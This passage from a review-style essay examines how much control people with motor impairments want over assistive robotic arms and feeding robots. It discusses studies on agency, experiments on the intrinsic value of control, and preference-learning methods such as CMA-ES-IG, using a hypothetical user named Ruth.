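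This study has a great advantage over the 2010 trial because everyone had tried the options they were choosing between. (Styler and colleagues cite the 2010 trial as part of their evidence on what people prefer "when users have a choice", but its participants did not have one.) But a better test of what Ruth would want would involve people with her level of injury using the arm at home for weeks.

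### When steering hardly works

Thirty healthy adults came to a different conclusion in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* by Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026). They worked in pairs, with one robot each, to serve themselves food and drink in a simulated kitchen. They selected things by looking at them instead of using joysticks. To choose between two actions, they imagined a movement while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity. They clenched their jaws to cancel a mistaken choice.

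Each pair tried three arrangements in random order. With assisted teleoperation, they guided the robot around the kitchen by looking at direction controls, and chose every object and action. With shared autonomy, they picked a destination and the robot drove there, but they still chose the objects and actions. With full automation, they chose only a meal and a drink.

| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
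|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that finished the task | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average completion time | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

Participants generally preferred full automation, especially for routine tasks. They rated it as significantly less work and easier to use than the other two arrangements, but they also wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. Douglas and colleagues don't report how many people favoured each arrangement, so the size of this majority can't be compared with the seven out of ten who preferred the joystick.

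These participants had good reason to give up control, because the controls barely worked. In tests, the software identified which of two movements a person was imagining with only 59% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Thirteen of the 15 pairs failed when they had the most control. Assisted teleoperation also required the user to select the object and give the command again if the robot dropped something, whereas the fully automatic robot kept trying by itself.

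The popcorn makers were in a much better position because, although their joystick was slow and tiring, at least eight out of ten people managed each step with it. They also had disabilities and may have valued the independence of doing the task themselves, while the healthy adults in the simulation had no independence to regain. The two results are compatible because people may accept a much slower method if it lets them do the job themselves, but not one that usually prevents them from doing it.

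The best mode here also depends on the measure. Full automation was by far the fastest, but slightly more pairs succeeded with shared autonomy (the difference was not statistically significant). If that difference were real, a user who cared most about getting the right dinner would have a performance reason to keep some control, while one who cared most about saving effort would not. Douglas and colleagues also note that full automation relied entirely on the unreliable brain signals to choose meals. If users could have picked their meals by eye, full automation might have had the higher success rate too.

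### Feeding

Eating is a hard test of how much slowness users of robotic arms will accept. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) quotes one experienced owner's estimate that it would take him about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth by teleoperation. The study's own robot took about a minute and a half.

In the study, the robot always moved the fork, and the ten participants, all with mobility impairments, were not offered teleoperation. The versions they tried differed in who made the decisions. In the version where the robot had the least autonomy, users chose how the fork should enter the fruit, how the food should approach their mouth, and when. In each of three other versions, the robot took over one of these decisions. Participants tried each of those three versions twice, once with a deliberate error by the robot.

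Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no significant difference in how users rated versions of the robot with different levels of autonomy. Users agreed that the least autonomous version required more effort than the fully automatic robot they had tried earlier, but were still willing to use it. Eight more people with disabilities watched videos of an actor using the robot, and their ratings of the versions didn't differ significantly either.

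With so few participants, this doesn't show that people were indifferent, and some had strong views. One, who was paralysed from the top of the neck down, disliked being consulted at each step and wanted to give a single command, then control only the robot's speed. Another preferred automation but wanted the robot to ask him what to do when something went wrong. An average rating across ten people can hide such differences, as can a single setting of α.

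More recent trials have taken place outside the laboratory. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a 2025 version with which people ate whole meals. Users select a piece of food by touching it in a picture and can pause the robot at any time. By default, the robot waits for permission before the next stage, but users can tell it to continue automatically. They can also take direct control of the arm.

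Six people with motor impairments used a robotic arm to eat a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The researchers did not show them the arm's direct controls. Each mouthful typically took one to about two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Even so, participants rated the robot above their caregivers for independence and for getting the next bite when they wanted it.

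Without the robot, these users relied on a caregiver to feed them and had to wait for the caregiver to offer each bite. A fully automatic robot gives them more control than they had before, though it may seem to take control away from someone who could otherwise steer the arm with a joystick. Studies that compare only levels of robot autonomy won't measure this gain.

One of the six then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. He has a spinal cord injury high in his neck and operates his devices with a joystick in his mouth. He told the researchers that it was "weirdly empowering" to feed himself, even if it took three times as long. He had also helped design the system and co-wrote the paper, so he was probably more patient with it than a typical customer. But he used it in enough different situations to reveal things a single session could not.

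### What makes people want more or less control

#### Errors

Mistakes by the machine are the best-supported reason for taking control back. During the home trial, bad lighting sometimes stopped the software from locating the user's face reliably. He didn't want a fork moving towards his eyes when the software might be wrong about where his face was, so he took over and steered it to his mouth himself. At first this took a tiring series of commands. He then found a resting position for the arm from which turning one joint brought the fork straight to his mouth, so he only had to press one button.

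When the robot struggled to pick up food, the user often let it move above the plate and then did the rest himself. The robot managed at least 80% of pick-ups by itself in only five of the ten meals. He said that he would have been frustrated if it had kept failing without letting him step in.

This kind of takeover doesn't sacrifice task performance. When the software can't find the user's mouth, the user is better at the task than the robot, so α* falls along with α_u. The same is true of a user who would rather steer because the robot spills things. Both proposals from the first section would give that person control and take it back once the robot became reliable, unless the person also liked to steer.

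But people may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the automatic group of the 2010 trial, users who needed more clicks to finish the task reported much less benefit from the arm (r = −0.90, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). In the manual group, the relationship was weak (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the robot's. With about five people in each group, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance. If it is real, users' satisfaction with two arms that fail equally often could differ greatly depending on whether the user or the machine was in control.

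Participants in the feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues said they could accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to deliver it properly about 25% of the time. None of them noticed an error that made the robot wait an extra five seconds.

#### Risk and difficulty

Earlier research conflicts on whether people want more help with difficult tasks. Javdani and colleagues cite evidence that they do, while Yang and colleagues cite evidence that people want less robot autonomy when a task is complex. Yang and colleagues suggest looking at a task's risk instead of its complexity. Sorting medicine bottles is simple, for example, but a mistake could be serious.

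The survey participants wanted more control when the risk was higher, but one of the people who made popcorn thought a robot should handle hot drinks more automatically for safety. Both views make sense if people want control to go to the user or the robot, whichever is less likely to cause an accident. A designer could measure the accident rate with each arrangement and show it to the user.

#### Fatigue

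Several participants in the popcorn study liked the idea of automatic movement as a backup for days when they felt ill or couldn't move well. One asked for help towards the end of the third run because they were tired. These comments fit the example of Ruth's tired evening in the first section.

None of the studies tested the same people both rested and tired, so it isn't clear how much fatigue changes what people choose. Researchers could easily test this by offering the same choice at the start and end of a long session. If fatigue makes people want more help, a setting chosen in the morning will be wrong by the evening, even for a user whose general attitude to control never changes.

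#### Severity of impairment

Several findings suggest that people with more severe impairments want more help. The injured men in the 2016 study increased the level of help. The relatively able wheelchair users in the popcorn study mostly preferred the joystick, and one suggested that a friend with a higher injury might benefit more from automation. In the campus feeding trial, a man who could already feed himself with other equipment gave the robot the lowest grade for usability, though he thought it would help people who couldn't.

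The feeding study of 2020 offers at most indirect support for this. The six participants with the most severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings than the other four when asked about control, effort and daily use. But their ratings were higher across the different versions of the robot, and the researchers found no sign that severity affected which version people preferred. The higher ratings may simply mean that a feeding robot is more useful to someone who can't eat without one.

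Severe impairment makes manual control take more time and effort. If eating one piece of fruit takes 45 minutes by hand, only a very determined person will insist on steering. But severely impaired people may still want to steer. The man in the home trial, one of the most severely paralysed people in any of these studies, took over when he thought it worthwhile and looked for ways to make it less work. When severely disabled users accept a lot of automation, designers should therefore check whether they dislike steering or just find it too demanding. If it is too demanding, a better control device would change their choice.

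#### Repetition

People who own a robotic arm use it for the same few jobs every day. Styler and colleagues report that current owners interviewed for a 2023 study by Wang, Styler and Ding valued automatic functions for repetitive or precise tasks, and wanted to stay in charge of setting those functions up. In the terms of the first section, they were willing to let the arm do the work as long as they decided what it would do.

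In short studies, every task is new, and participants may enjoy steering a robot more than they would after a year of doing it. Those who have never owned a robotic arm may also underestimate how much time automation would save them over hundreds of meals. Both effects would make manual control look more popular than it would be at home.

Repetition also makes people better at steering. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, the manual group caught up with the automatic group within three weeks. Once a job is routine, doing it by hand is less interesting but also takes less time. Whether owners end up steering more or less depends on which of these matters more to them, and on whether the software also improves.

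#### Company and hurry

In the first section, Ruth wanted to lift her own cup because she had friends over for lunch. None of these studies tested whether company makes people want to do more for themselves, but they do suggest that having company changes which kinds of control are convenient.

When people ate alone with the 2020 feeding robot, they preferred to give it spoken commands. When they ate with a caregiver, they mostly rated a screen higher, and one participant complained that speaking to the robot interrupted the conversation. The robot was fully automatic in both cases, so these preferences concerned how to give commands rather than how much to control. But the interruptions could easily affect how much control people want too. Nanavati and colleagues found that people who operated the robot by voice or with a mouth joystick could not do so while talking or chewing. If the robot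 needs permission for every movement at a sociable dinner, such a user will have to interrupt the conversation to keep eating.

Time pressure also affected how the man who tried the robot at home felt about it. He enjoyed it at dinner but felt rushed at breakfast, when he thought he should be working. He had hoped to work while eating, but the robot needed too much of his attention. He also felt that he could have taken one bite every half hour without guilt if the researchers had not been waiting for him to finish.

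His caregivers' time was also limited. If setting up the robot took too long, he expected them to say they would just feed him themselves, which he thought would be reasonable. He would then lose far more control over his meal than if he let the robot choose the angle of the fork. For a user in his position, saving a few minutes of setup could protect his independence better than adding another manual control.

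## Why people want control over a device that could do the task for them

The man who ate with the feeding robot at home took over the fork when the software lost track of his face. More accurate software would have removed that reason for taking control, but it would probably not have persuaded the person making popcorn who thought it was cowardly to accept help.

People can want control as a means to something else, such as a dry shirt, or they can want it for itself. Designers need to know which, because it determines whether the conflict between the two proposals will last. If Ruth steers only because the arm sometimes spills, engineers can end the conflict by building an arm that doesn't. If she steers because she likes lifting her own cup, she will still want to steer even when the arm is perfect. She will then give up more task performance by steering, since T(α*) will have risen while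 her own steering is no better.

### Control as a means

The most obvious practical reason for wanting control is to catch errors, but Ruth may also want to know where the arm will go next. An arm could deliver every drink safely and still alarm her by approaching from an unexpected side. Showing her the planned route might help with that, but raising the arm's success rate wouldn't.

Ruth may also want to keep up her skills. *Exploring a GPT-based large language model for variable autonomy* (Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken, 2024) cites evidence that fully autonomous robots may discourage people with motor impairments from using the physical abilities they still have. A more reliable robot arm could make this worse, because Ruth would need to use her own hand less often. So even if people want control only as a means to an end, better machines will not remove every reason to want it.

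Some evidence fits both explanations. Lakhnati and colleagues also describe research in which people had fewer symptoms of stress and a lower heart rate when they controlled a robot manually than when it acted autonomously. They may have been calmer because they could prevent accidents, or because they liked being in charge. A researcher could find out which by removing the practical reasons one by one. Suppose Ruth's arm never spilled, she could see its route in advance, and she practised her steering at another time of day. If she still reached for the joystick, she would want control for its own sake.

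### How people sense that they are in control

Ruth might want a sense of agency over the cup's movement for its own sake. According to the comparator model, a leading explanation of where this sense comes from, people who act compare the outcome they expect with what actually happens. If they notice a difference, their sense of agency weakens.

Suppose Ruth pushes the stick to the right and expects the gripper to go right. If it does, she feels that she moved it. If it also drifts forwards because the software is correcting her course towards the cup, the movement doesn't match what she expected and feels less like her own.

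Researchers measure agency in two main ways. The simpler way is a questionnaire in which people rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." The ratings record a judgement, which people may reach by thinking about what the machine was probably doing.

The other method relies on an effect called intentional binding: people tend to underestimate the delay between an action and its result when they caused the result. If an object on a screen moves 400 milliseconds after Ruth presses a button, she might guess 300 milliseconds when her press caused the movement, but about 400 when it didn't. The difference is an indirect sign of agency, which researchers can measure without asking her whether she felt in control. But they have to keep stopping people to ask for time estimates, which would be awkward while someone is trying to drink.

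### What happens to agency as help increases

Collier and colleagues used their dial-controlled arm to test how help affects the sense of agency. They recruited 24 people through a university research centre in Pittsburgh, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. The joystick moved the gripper in all three directions without mode switches. The software was given the target object in advance and always steered straight towards it.

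The software affected only the direction of movement. Participants set the speed with the joystick, and the arm stayed still unless they used the joystick. So even at α = 1, nominally full autonomy, they decided when the arm moved.

In the first part of the study, each person guided the arm to a small can in five pairs of attempts, without knowing the level of help. After each pair, they said which attempt had involved more help, or that the two were equal. When α differed by 0.2 or more, more than half answered correctly. When it differed by only 0.1, most said the two attempts were equal. In the earlier example, Ruth's request for "less" lowered α from 0.30 to 0.25, a change that most of these participants would probably have missed.

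After the second attempt in each pair, participants rated four statements about whether the arm obeyed them, whether they controlled it, whether it moved as they intended and whether they caused its movement. Their ratings fell as α rose from 0 to 1, mostly in the middle of the range. Ratings at 0 and 0.25 did not differ significantly, nor did those at 0.75 and 1. A designer might therefore be able to add a little help with almost no loss in users' sense of agency, although a study of 24 people could have missed a small drop.

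Collier and colleagues then compared the average agency rating with the length of the gripper's path, their measure of task performance. A longer path meant worse performance, because the arm had wandered on its way to the can. People tended to report more agency when the path was longer (r(118) = 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). At high levels of α, some attempts still had both a nearly direct path and an agency rating above the midpoint of the scale.

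This correlation doesn't show that taking an indirect path makes people feel in control, or that two people with the same amount of help would face the same trade-off. The software always aimed straight at the can, so raising α almost inevitably shortened the path, and it also lowered the agency ratings. Two measures that both depend on α will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

The calculation also treats its 120 data points as independent, although they came from 24 people who each gave five ratings. Some people may give higher ratings than others throughout, and the p-value that Collier and colleagues report (below 0.000000001) doesn't account for this. The fall in agency is large and consistent enough that a better analysis would probably still find it, but the exact strength of its relationship with path length is uncertain.

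### What people did with the dial

The second part of the study came closer to measuring what users want. Each participant made eight attempts to grasp a tall bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The dial started at 0.5 every time, and participants could turn it before or during any attempt. The researchers told them that speed didn't matter.

The average α was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20.3%, and at 0 in 4.7%. In two-thirds of the trials, nobody touched the dial after the attempt began. Only 15.6% of all trials included a change during the attempt large enough for people to notice, by the standard of the first part.

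These figures don't establish that most people prefer an even split, because a participant who liked α = 0.5 and one who didn't bother to adjust the dial would have produced the same data. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced people, and they suspect that adjusting the dial while steering was too much to think about. Starting the dial at a random value each time would have helped separate preference from inertia.

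The percentages look more reliable than they are because each person completed several trials. Thirteen people who never touched the dial would have produced 104 trials at 0.5, about as many as in the whole study. The 53.6% figure therefore can't be read as the share of people who want a certain level of help.

Surprisingly, trials near full help outnumbered trials with no help by about four to one. If people strongly valued the agency they had reported losing in the first part, more of them should have turned the dial down, especially as they had no reason to hurry. Collier and colleagues conclude that the level of help that produces the best performance might not be the one people prefer. The participants' ratings do show that help can reduce agency, but their dial settings provide little evidence that they minded.

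The participants also had little at stake, since they were not selected for having a disability and could presumably pick up a bottle by hand. Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently and plan to repeat the study with people who have limited arm movement.

### The disagreement angle

A system that adjusts its help to protect agency can't stop every few seconds to hand out a questionnaire. Collier and colleagues propose a substitute that software can calculate continuously, the disagreement angle. It is the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the arm was told to go:

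θ_d = arctan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

The first term is the size of the cross product, which grows as the angle between the two directions approaches 90°. The second is the dot product, which is positive when the angle is less than 90° and negative when it is more. The angle is 0° if the directions match exactly and 180° if they are opposite.

Ruth's earlier command of (1, 0) produced a blend of (0.88, 0.24) at α = 0.3. Their cross product is 0.24 and their dot product is 0.88, so the angle between them is about 15.3°. After she asks for less help, at α = 0.25, the angle falls to about 12.5°. The table also includes the case where she pulls straight back from somebody else's coffee while the robot pushes forwards.

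| Ruth's command | α | Command to the arm | Disagreement angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.25 | (0.9, 0.2) | 12.5° |
| Right | 0.30 | (0.88, 0.24) | 15.3° |
| Right | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 53.1° |
| Straight back | 0.40 | (0, −0.2) | 0° |
| Straight back | 0.60 | (0, 0.2) | 180° |

In the fourth row, the angle is zero, but the arm backs away at only a fifth of the speed Ruth asked for, which she would surely notice. This wasn't a problem in the study, because the joystick set the speed, but designers who blend speed as well as direction would need to measure both.

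The angle also depends on which way the user pushes. If Ruth pushes exactly towards the cup, the angle is zero at every level of α, even when her choice of direction has no effect. The comparator model implies that she would feel in control, since the arm goes where she expects. She might judge otherwise if she knew how the software worked.

In the study, large angles mostly went with low agency ratings. Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle may capture the feeling of agency but not the judgement of it. However, they checked the angle against a questionnaire, which measures the judgement. Intentional binding would be a better test of this suggestion.

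Even a perfect measure of agency might not measure what Ruth wants. If she wants to lift the cup in front of her friends, she may want to really do it herself. A designer could keep the angle small by correcting her course so gently that she never notices. She would then feel in control while doing less than she believes, which would not satisfy a wish to be in control.

### When help leaves agency intact

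Collier and colleagues cite several experiments in which automation maintained or improved agency. In 2017, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura reported that people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance, even when they knew they were being helped. In 2021, Wen and colleagues reported that help with slowing down eased the trade-off between agency and driving performance.

The comparator model can fit these results if people compare outcomes, as well as movements, with what they expected. Suppose Ruth's hand shakes and, without help, the gripper keeps missing the cup. The arm follows her stick exactly, but she doesn't get the result she expected. Software that steadied the gripper would help her get that result by making the arm follow her hand less closely. Whether she felt more or less in control would depend on whether she noticed the better result or the altered movement.

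The study by Collier and colleagues was likely to detect a loss of agency and miss a gain. Its four statements were all about the arm's movement, not about whether participants felt responsible for reaching the can. It also didn't include anyone who couldn't otherwise do the task. For someone whose joystick commands usually fail, help might add more agency than it takes away.

Collier and colleagues also warn that results from one kind of automation may not apply to another, because "automation" in these experiments can mean anything from help with a moving cursor to software for air traffic control. Their own arm used one kind of help, with software that continuously bends the user's path towards a known object. Ruth might react differently to an arm that followed her exactly until she pressed a button for help.

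### Putting a price on control

A designer can't use ratings of agency to work out how much task performance a user would give up for it. Economists have tried to measure this with money. They distinguish a decision's instrumental value, the better results a person expects from making it, from its intrinsic value, which is what making it is worth to them beyond those results.

Overconfidence makes it hard to tell whether people value control for its own sake or because they expect to perform better with it. Ruth might refuse the arm's help because she overestimates how well she drives it herself. If so, good evidence about her performance should change her mind. To show that people value control for its own sake, researchers have to show that they keep it even when they expect to do worse as a result.

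Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) did this with a quiz in *The Control Premium*. As their 2012 draft describes, participants, mostly students, looked briefly at ten logic questions from their own quiz and ten from a partner's. For each question, they estimated the chance that the person answering it would get it right, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. They then made a series of choices between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a certain question correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly.

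Suppose a participant thinks she has a 50% chance of winning $20 if she bets on herself and a 55% chance if she bets on her partner. By her own estimates, betting on herself lowers her expected winnings by $1 (5% of $20). Overconfidence can't explain that choice, because any overconfidence is already included in her 50% estimate.

In the draft, people would have bet on themselves 56.3% of the time if they had wanted only to maximise their expected winnings, given their own estimates. They actually did so 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider when their estimates for the two bets were within ten percentage points of each other. In those cases they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% that would have maximised their expected winnings. People preferred to rely on themselves when it cost them little in expected winnings, but they almost always took the better bet when the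 estimates differed by more than 20 points.

The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets in exchange for control, but participants differed widely. By the researchers' stricter method, 18 of 69 participants were willing to pay for control, 45 were not, and six would pay to avoid it.

The published version reports a larger gap. People bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, against a predicted 56.4%. In the draft, 64.9% was the rate among a separate group of 22 people who had not estimated any probabilities. If the published figure comes from that group, the gap compares one group's choices with another group's beliefs, so it could partly reflect differences in confidence between the two groups. But people in the main experiment could see their own estimates when they chose, and may have felt foolish picking the worse bet.

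People may also have avoided betting on their partners because they knew less about them. Owens and colleagues tested this by giving some participants more information, including the partner's score on an earlier quiz. In this group, the overall gap shrank to 0.4 percentage points, but the average person's estimated premium did not fall. The researchers conclude that uncertainty about the partner doesn't explain the preference for control, but the results are too mixed to be sure.

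### Paying to overrule an algorithm

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) ran an experiment closer to Ruth's situation, because participants could leave the decision to a machine. They asked people in London to pick the better of two coloured shapes. A correct choice won £10 in one block of trials and avoided losing £10 in another. Unknown to the participants, the results were random, so everyone was right half the time and a choice was worth £5 on average in the winning block.

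After 120 practice trials, participants decided whether to hand each choice to an algorithm, knowing its success rate and fee. Delegating was the better option in half the trials, but people did it in only 29%. They kept the choice for themselves almost half the time when they should have delegated, but delegated only about 5% of the time when they should have kept it.

On average, an algorithm's choice had to be worth an estimated £8.15 before people were as likely to delegate as not, so they were giving up £3.15 to make a choice worth £5 themselves. In the losing block, the equivalent estimate was £4.18. Across all their actual choices, people lost about £0.70 per trial compared with delegating perfectly.

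Participants believed they were right 56.7% of the time instead of 50%. After allowing for each person's belief, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still found a control premium of £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. If that is correct, people may keep doing a task themselves even when a machine has a known success rate higher than theirs.

However, the allowance for overconfidence was fairly crude, because participants estimated their accuracy only once, at the end, for the whole task. Someone who estimated 57% overall might have felt 80% sure about a particular pair of shapes and kept control of that choice to earn more money. Owens and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about each question separately.

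Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that people knew their choices were costing them money, because participants' estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. But individual estimates correlated only moderately with actual performance (r = 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains, the latter just short of significance). Many participants may have known roughly how often they chose badly without knowing on which trials.

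The things people choose for themselves usually suit them better, and people learn more from results they have brought about. The researchers speculate that after enough experience of this, people may come to value control in itself and enjoy choosing even when it has no practical benefit. On this account, Ruth could have first wanted to steer because it got her what she wanted, and kept wanting to after the arm became better at it than she was. Many years of using reliable machines might weaken such a wish, but buying one would not remove it immediately.

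### What the value of control consists of

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed another way to use people's choices to measure how much they value deciding. They found that a large majority of their Swiss participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefits. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and got very similar results for individuals.

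*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that distinguished three motives for wanting control: a desire for independence from other people, for power and for self-reliance. People in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect.

Self-reliance and independence from other people could favour different designs for Ruth. A fully automatic arm would free her from waiting for a caregiver, a benefit that users of the feeding robot valued, but she would still be relying on the arm rather than on herself. If the result from France and Japan also holds for assistive devices, some users will want to control the device themselves even when no other person is involved.

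Other people would rather not have control. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* cites evidence that people sometimes don't want choice, and describes how they give up freedom to leaders in return for economic security, particularly when their own decisions are ineffective. Similarly, in the previous section's simulated kitchen, people with barely usable controls preferred full automation. People may also avoid control because they don't want the responsibility. In the model of delegation in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, handing over a decision can leave a person worse off, because they lose control, or better off, because someone else is answerable for the result. For that reason, Ruth might be glad to let the arm carry a full glass over her friend's laptop.

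All these experiments measured how much people valued making decisions themselves, and most used small sums of money. None involved the physical work of moving a cup, so we can't convert a premium of 8% to 15% into the extra seconds people would accept at the joystick. The popcorn makers said they would accept a far larger sacrifice, but only the people in the money experiments could lose anything by their choice.

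Users may also be more willing to hand over a task if they have shaped how the machine does it. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants in a game about shared risk generally preferred acting for themselves to delegating to an artificial agent. When they could customise the agent, more of them were willing to delegate again. Ruth might also be more willing to delegate if she could teach the arm how she likes to drink.

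## How a system learns what its user wants

Ruth could teach the arm how she likes to drink by turning a dial, saying what she wants, choosing between movements the arm shows her, or just using the arm while the software looks for patterns in what she does. Any of these methods can give the designer the wrong value of α_u.

Some of the most careful measurements of what users want come from studies of artificial feet and exoskeletons, which are powered frames worn on the body. Many of the settings, such as ankle stiffness, reflect preferences about the process rather than control preferences, but the studies are useful because researchers asked people for the same setting many times and checked whether the answers agreed.

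### Setting it directly

When a user turns a dial, the device gets a single value that it can use at once. In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) gave seven people with a below-knee amputation a dial that adjusted the stiffness of an artificial foot's ankle between steps as they walked on a treadmill. A softer ankle absorbs more of each step's shock but gives less support as the body moves forward over the foot.

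The dial had no markings or end stops, so participants had to go by feel. They explored the whole range from "uncomfortably soft" to "uncomfortably stiff" and then chose a stiffness. The researchers moved the stiffness to a random value within 25% of that choice and asked them to search again. This stopped people from just accepting the value they started with, although each new search still began fairly close to their last answer.

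Dials become harder to use when there are several things to set. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 healthy people who had never worn a hip exoskeleton adjust one with a thumbstick. They could change four timings, which determined when in each stride the motors pushed the thigh forwards or backwards. They typically tried about 30 combinations, and took 10.9 minutes on average to find one they liked.

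Participants could change several timings before testing the result, but in 97.5% of cases they changed only one. If the best value for one timing depends on the other three, someone who searches this way can settle on a combination that no single change improves, and miss a better one that requires changing several timings together. Some participants also tried values on only one side of the starting point.

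### Saying it in words

A spoken request usually gives the software a direction and a rough size of change, which someone has to translate into numbers. This translation can go wrong. When users asked a robotic arm for "less" help, it sometimes gave slightly more.

Learning what the user wants is harder still when the user describes a feeling. Shepherd and Rouse (2020), in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, point out that patients are unlikely to ask for a softer ankle in technical terms, but may complain that they seem to be walking uphill. The prosthetist, who fits the artificial limb, has to work out which adjustment would help. In one of the study's experiments, prosthetists could ask for a "large", "moderate", "small" or "tiny" change in stiffness. They weren't told that these meant 28%, 18%, 7% and 3.5%, so they had to learn the size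 of each step by watching the patient walk.

Ruth could say, "Let me lift it myself when I have friends over," which covers many future occasions. This is a big advantage of words over a dial, which records only what she wants now.

### Choosing between options

Ruth may find it easier to recognise what she likes than to describe it. She could try two arrangements with the arm and say which was better. In arrangement A, she steers the last ten centimetres, and in B, the arm does. The software then needs a way to estimate from her answers how much she likes each arrangement.

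The usual method gives each option a score r, often called its reward, and assumes that people choose the higher-scoring option more often but not always. The probability that Ruth picks A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0.95 if A is ahead by 3.

The software has to infer the scores from Ruth's choices. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to A being ahead by 1 and behind by 1. If Ruth picks A once, the probability that A is ahead rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If she picks A in three of the first four comparisons, it reaches 0.88, so one surprising answer doesn't ruin the estimate.

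The same model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the user picks the best option and then the best of the rest. With three options scored 2, 1 and 0, the chance of the user ranking them in exactly that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. Under this model, a user with stable preferences would still get the order of these options slightly wrong about half the time.

Only the difference between scores affects the probabilities, so an r of 2 has no meaning by itself. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) also includes a number β for how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β multiplies the difference in scores, a careful user with a mild preference and a careless user with a strong one can give the same answers, and the software can't distinguish them by their choices alone.

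The model also estimates wishes poorly when they depend on something it doesn't record. Suppose Ruth always steers at lunch and always lets the arm do it in the evening. Software that ignores the time of day will record her choosing A half the time and estimate that she is indifferent. But she has a firm preference at each meal, and an α halfway between the two would be wrong at both.

### How CMA-ES-IG picks the options

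Comparing options takes time, so it matters which ones the software shows. *Improving through Interaction* presents Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies with Information Gain (CMA-ES-IG), a method that combines two older approaches.

All three methods describe each movement with a list of numbers, called features, and score it by taking a weighted sum of them. The features might include the height at which the arm hands over a cup and how slowly it approaches. The software has to learn the weights, which represent how much the user cares about each feature.

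One older approach, known as maximising information gain, chooses the questions from which the software will learn the most. It shows the user very different movements that it predicts she will like equally, because her ranking will then reveal a preference it hasn't yet learned. If it has learned that Ruth likes a slow approach but has learned nothing about height, it will show her movements at very different heights. The drawback is that as its estimate of her preferences improves, the movements it rates equally become ones she finds about equally mediocre, so the arm may keep showing her movements she doesn't like even when the estimate is almost exactly right.

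The other approach, CMA-ES, draws movements at random from a region around its current best guess. After each ranking, it moves the centre of this region towards the movements the user ranked highly and changes the region's shape to explore promising directions. Ruth sees the arm improve, but the options are often so similar that she has trouble ranking them, and her mistakes can move the search in the wrong direction.

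CMA-ES-IG draws a large batch of movements, as CMA-ES does. It then sorts them into one group for each option it will show, and picks the movement at the centre of each group. The options are close enough to the best guess to be good, but different enough from each other for the user to rank. In Ruth's case, they might all be fairly slow but arrive at different heights.

The researchers first tested the methods on 100 simulated users, who each ranked 30 sets of four options. Information gain learned the weights most accurately when there were four or eight features. With 16 or 32, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, and it showed better options on average whatever the number of features. But the simulated users chose by the same kind of formula that the software used to interpret their choices, and real people may not.

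Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then used the three methods to teach two robots. A Jaco arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made happy, sad or angry gestures. Participants ranked three movements at a time and could save a favourite to compare with later ones. These are their average ratings:

| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
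| Robot adapted to the user (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall rank (0 worst, 2 best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG did significantly better in every comparison except the one with information gain on ease of use. The researchers combined the results for the two robots because they had few participants, so we can't tell how well CMA-ES-IG did with the arm alone.

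These ratings measure what people thought of the teaching process, not whether the robot learned the right movement or whether participants would have chosen the same one a week later. The options also limited what people could express. Every handover took nine seconds, so participants couldn't indicate that they wanted the cup sooner.

The study didn't measure control preferences either, because participants did the same share of the task whichever movement they ranked first. A designer could use the method to find α_u by including options that leave different shares of the task to the user. But Ruth would have to try each option with the joystick, because she couldn't learn from watching the arm how tiring it is to steer the last ten centimetres.

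### Inferring it from behaviour

Software can also learn from people's demonstrations, corrections or bodily signals instead of asking them questions. This avoids interrupting Ruth's lunch, but what she does depends on her device and her abilities as well as her wishes.

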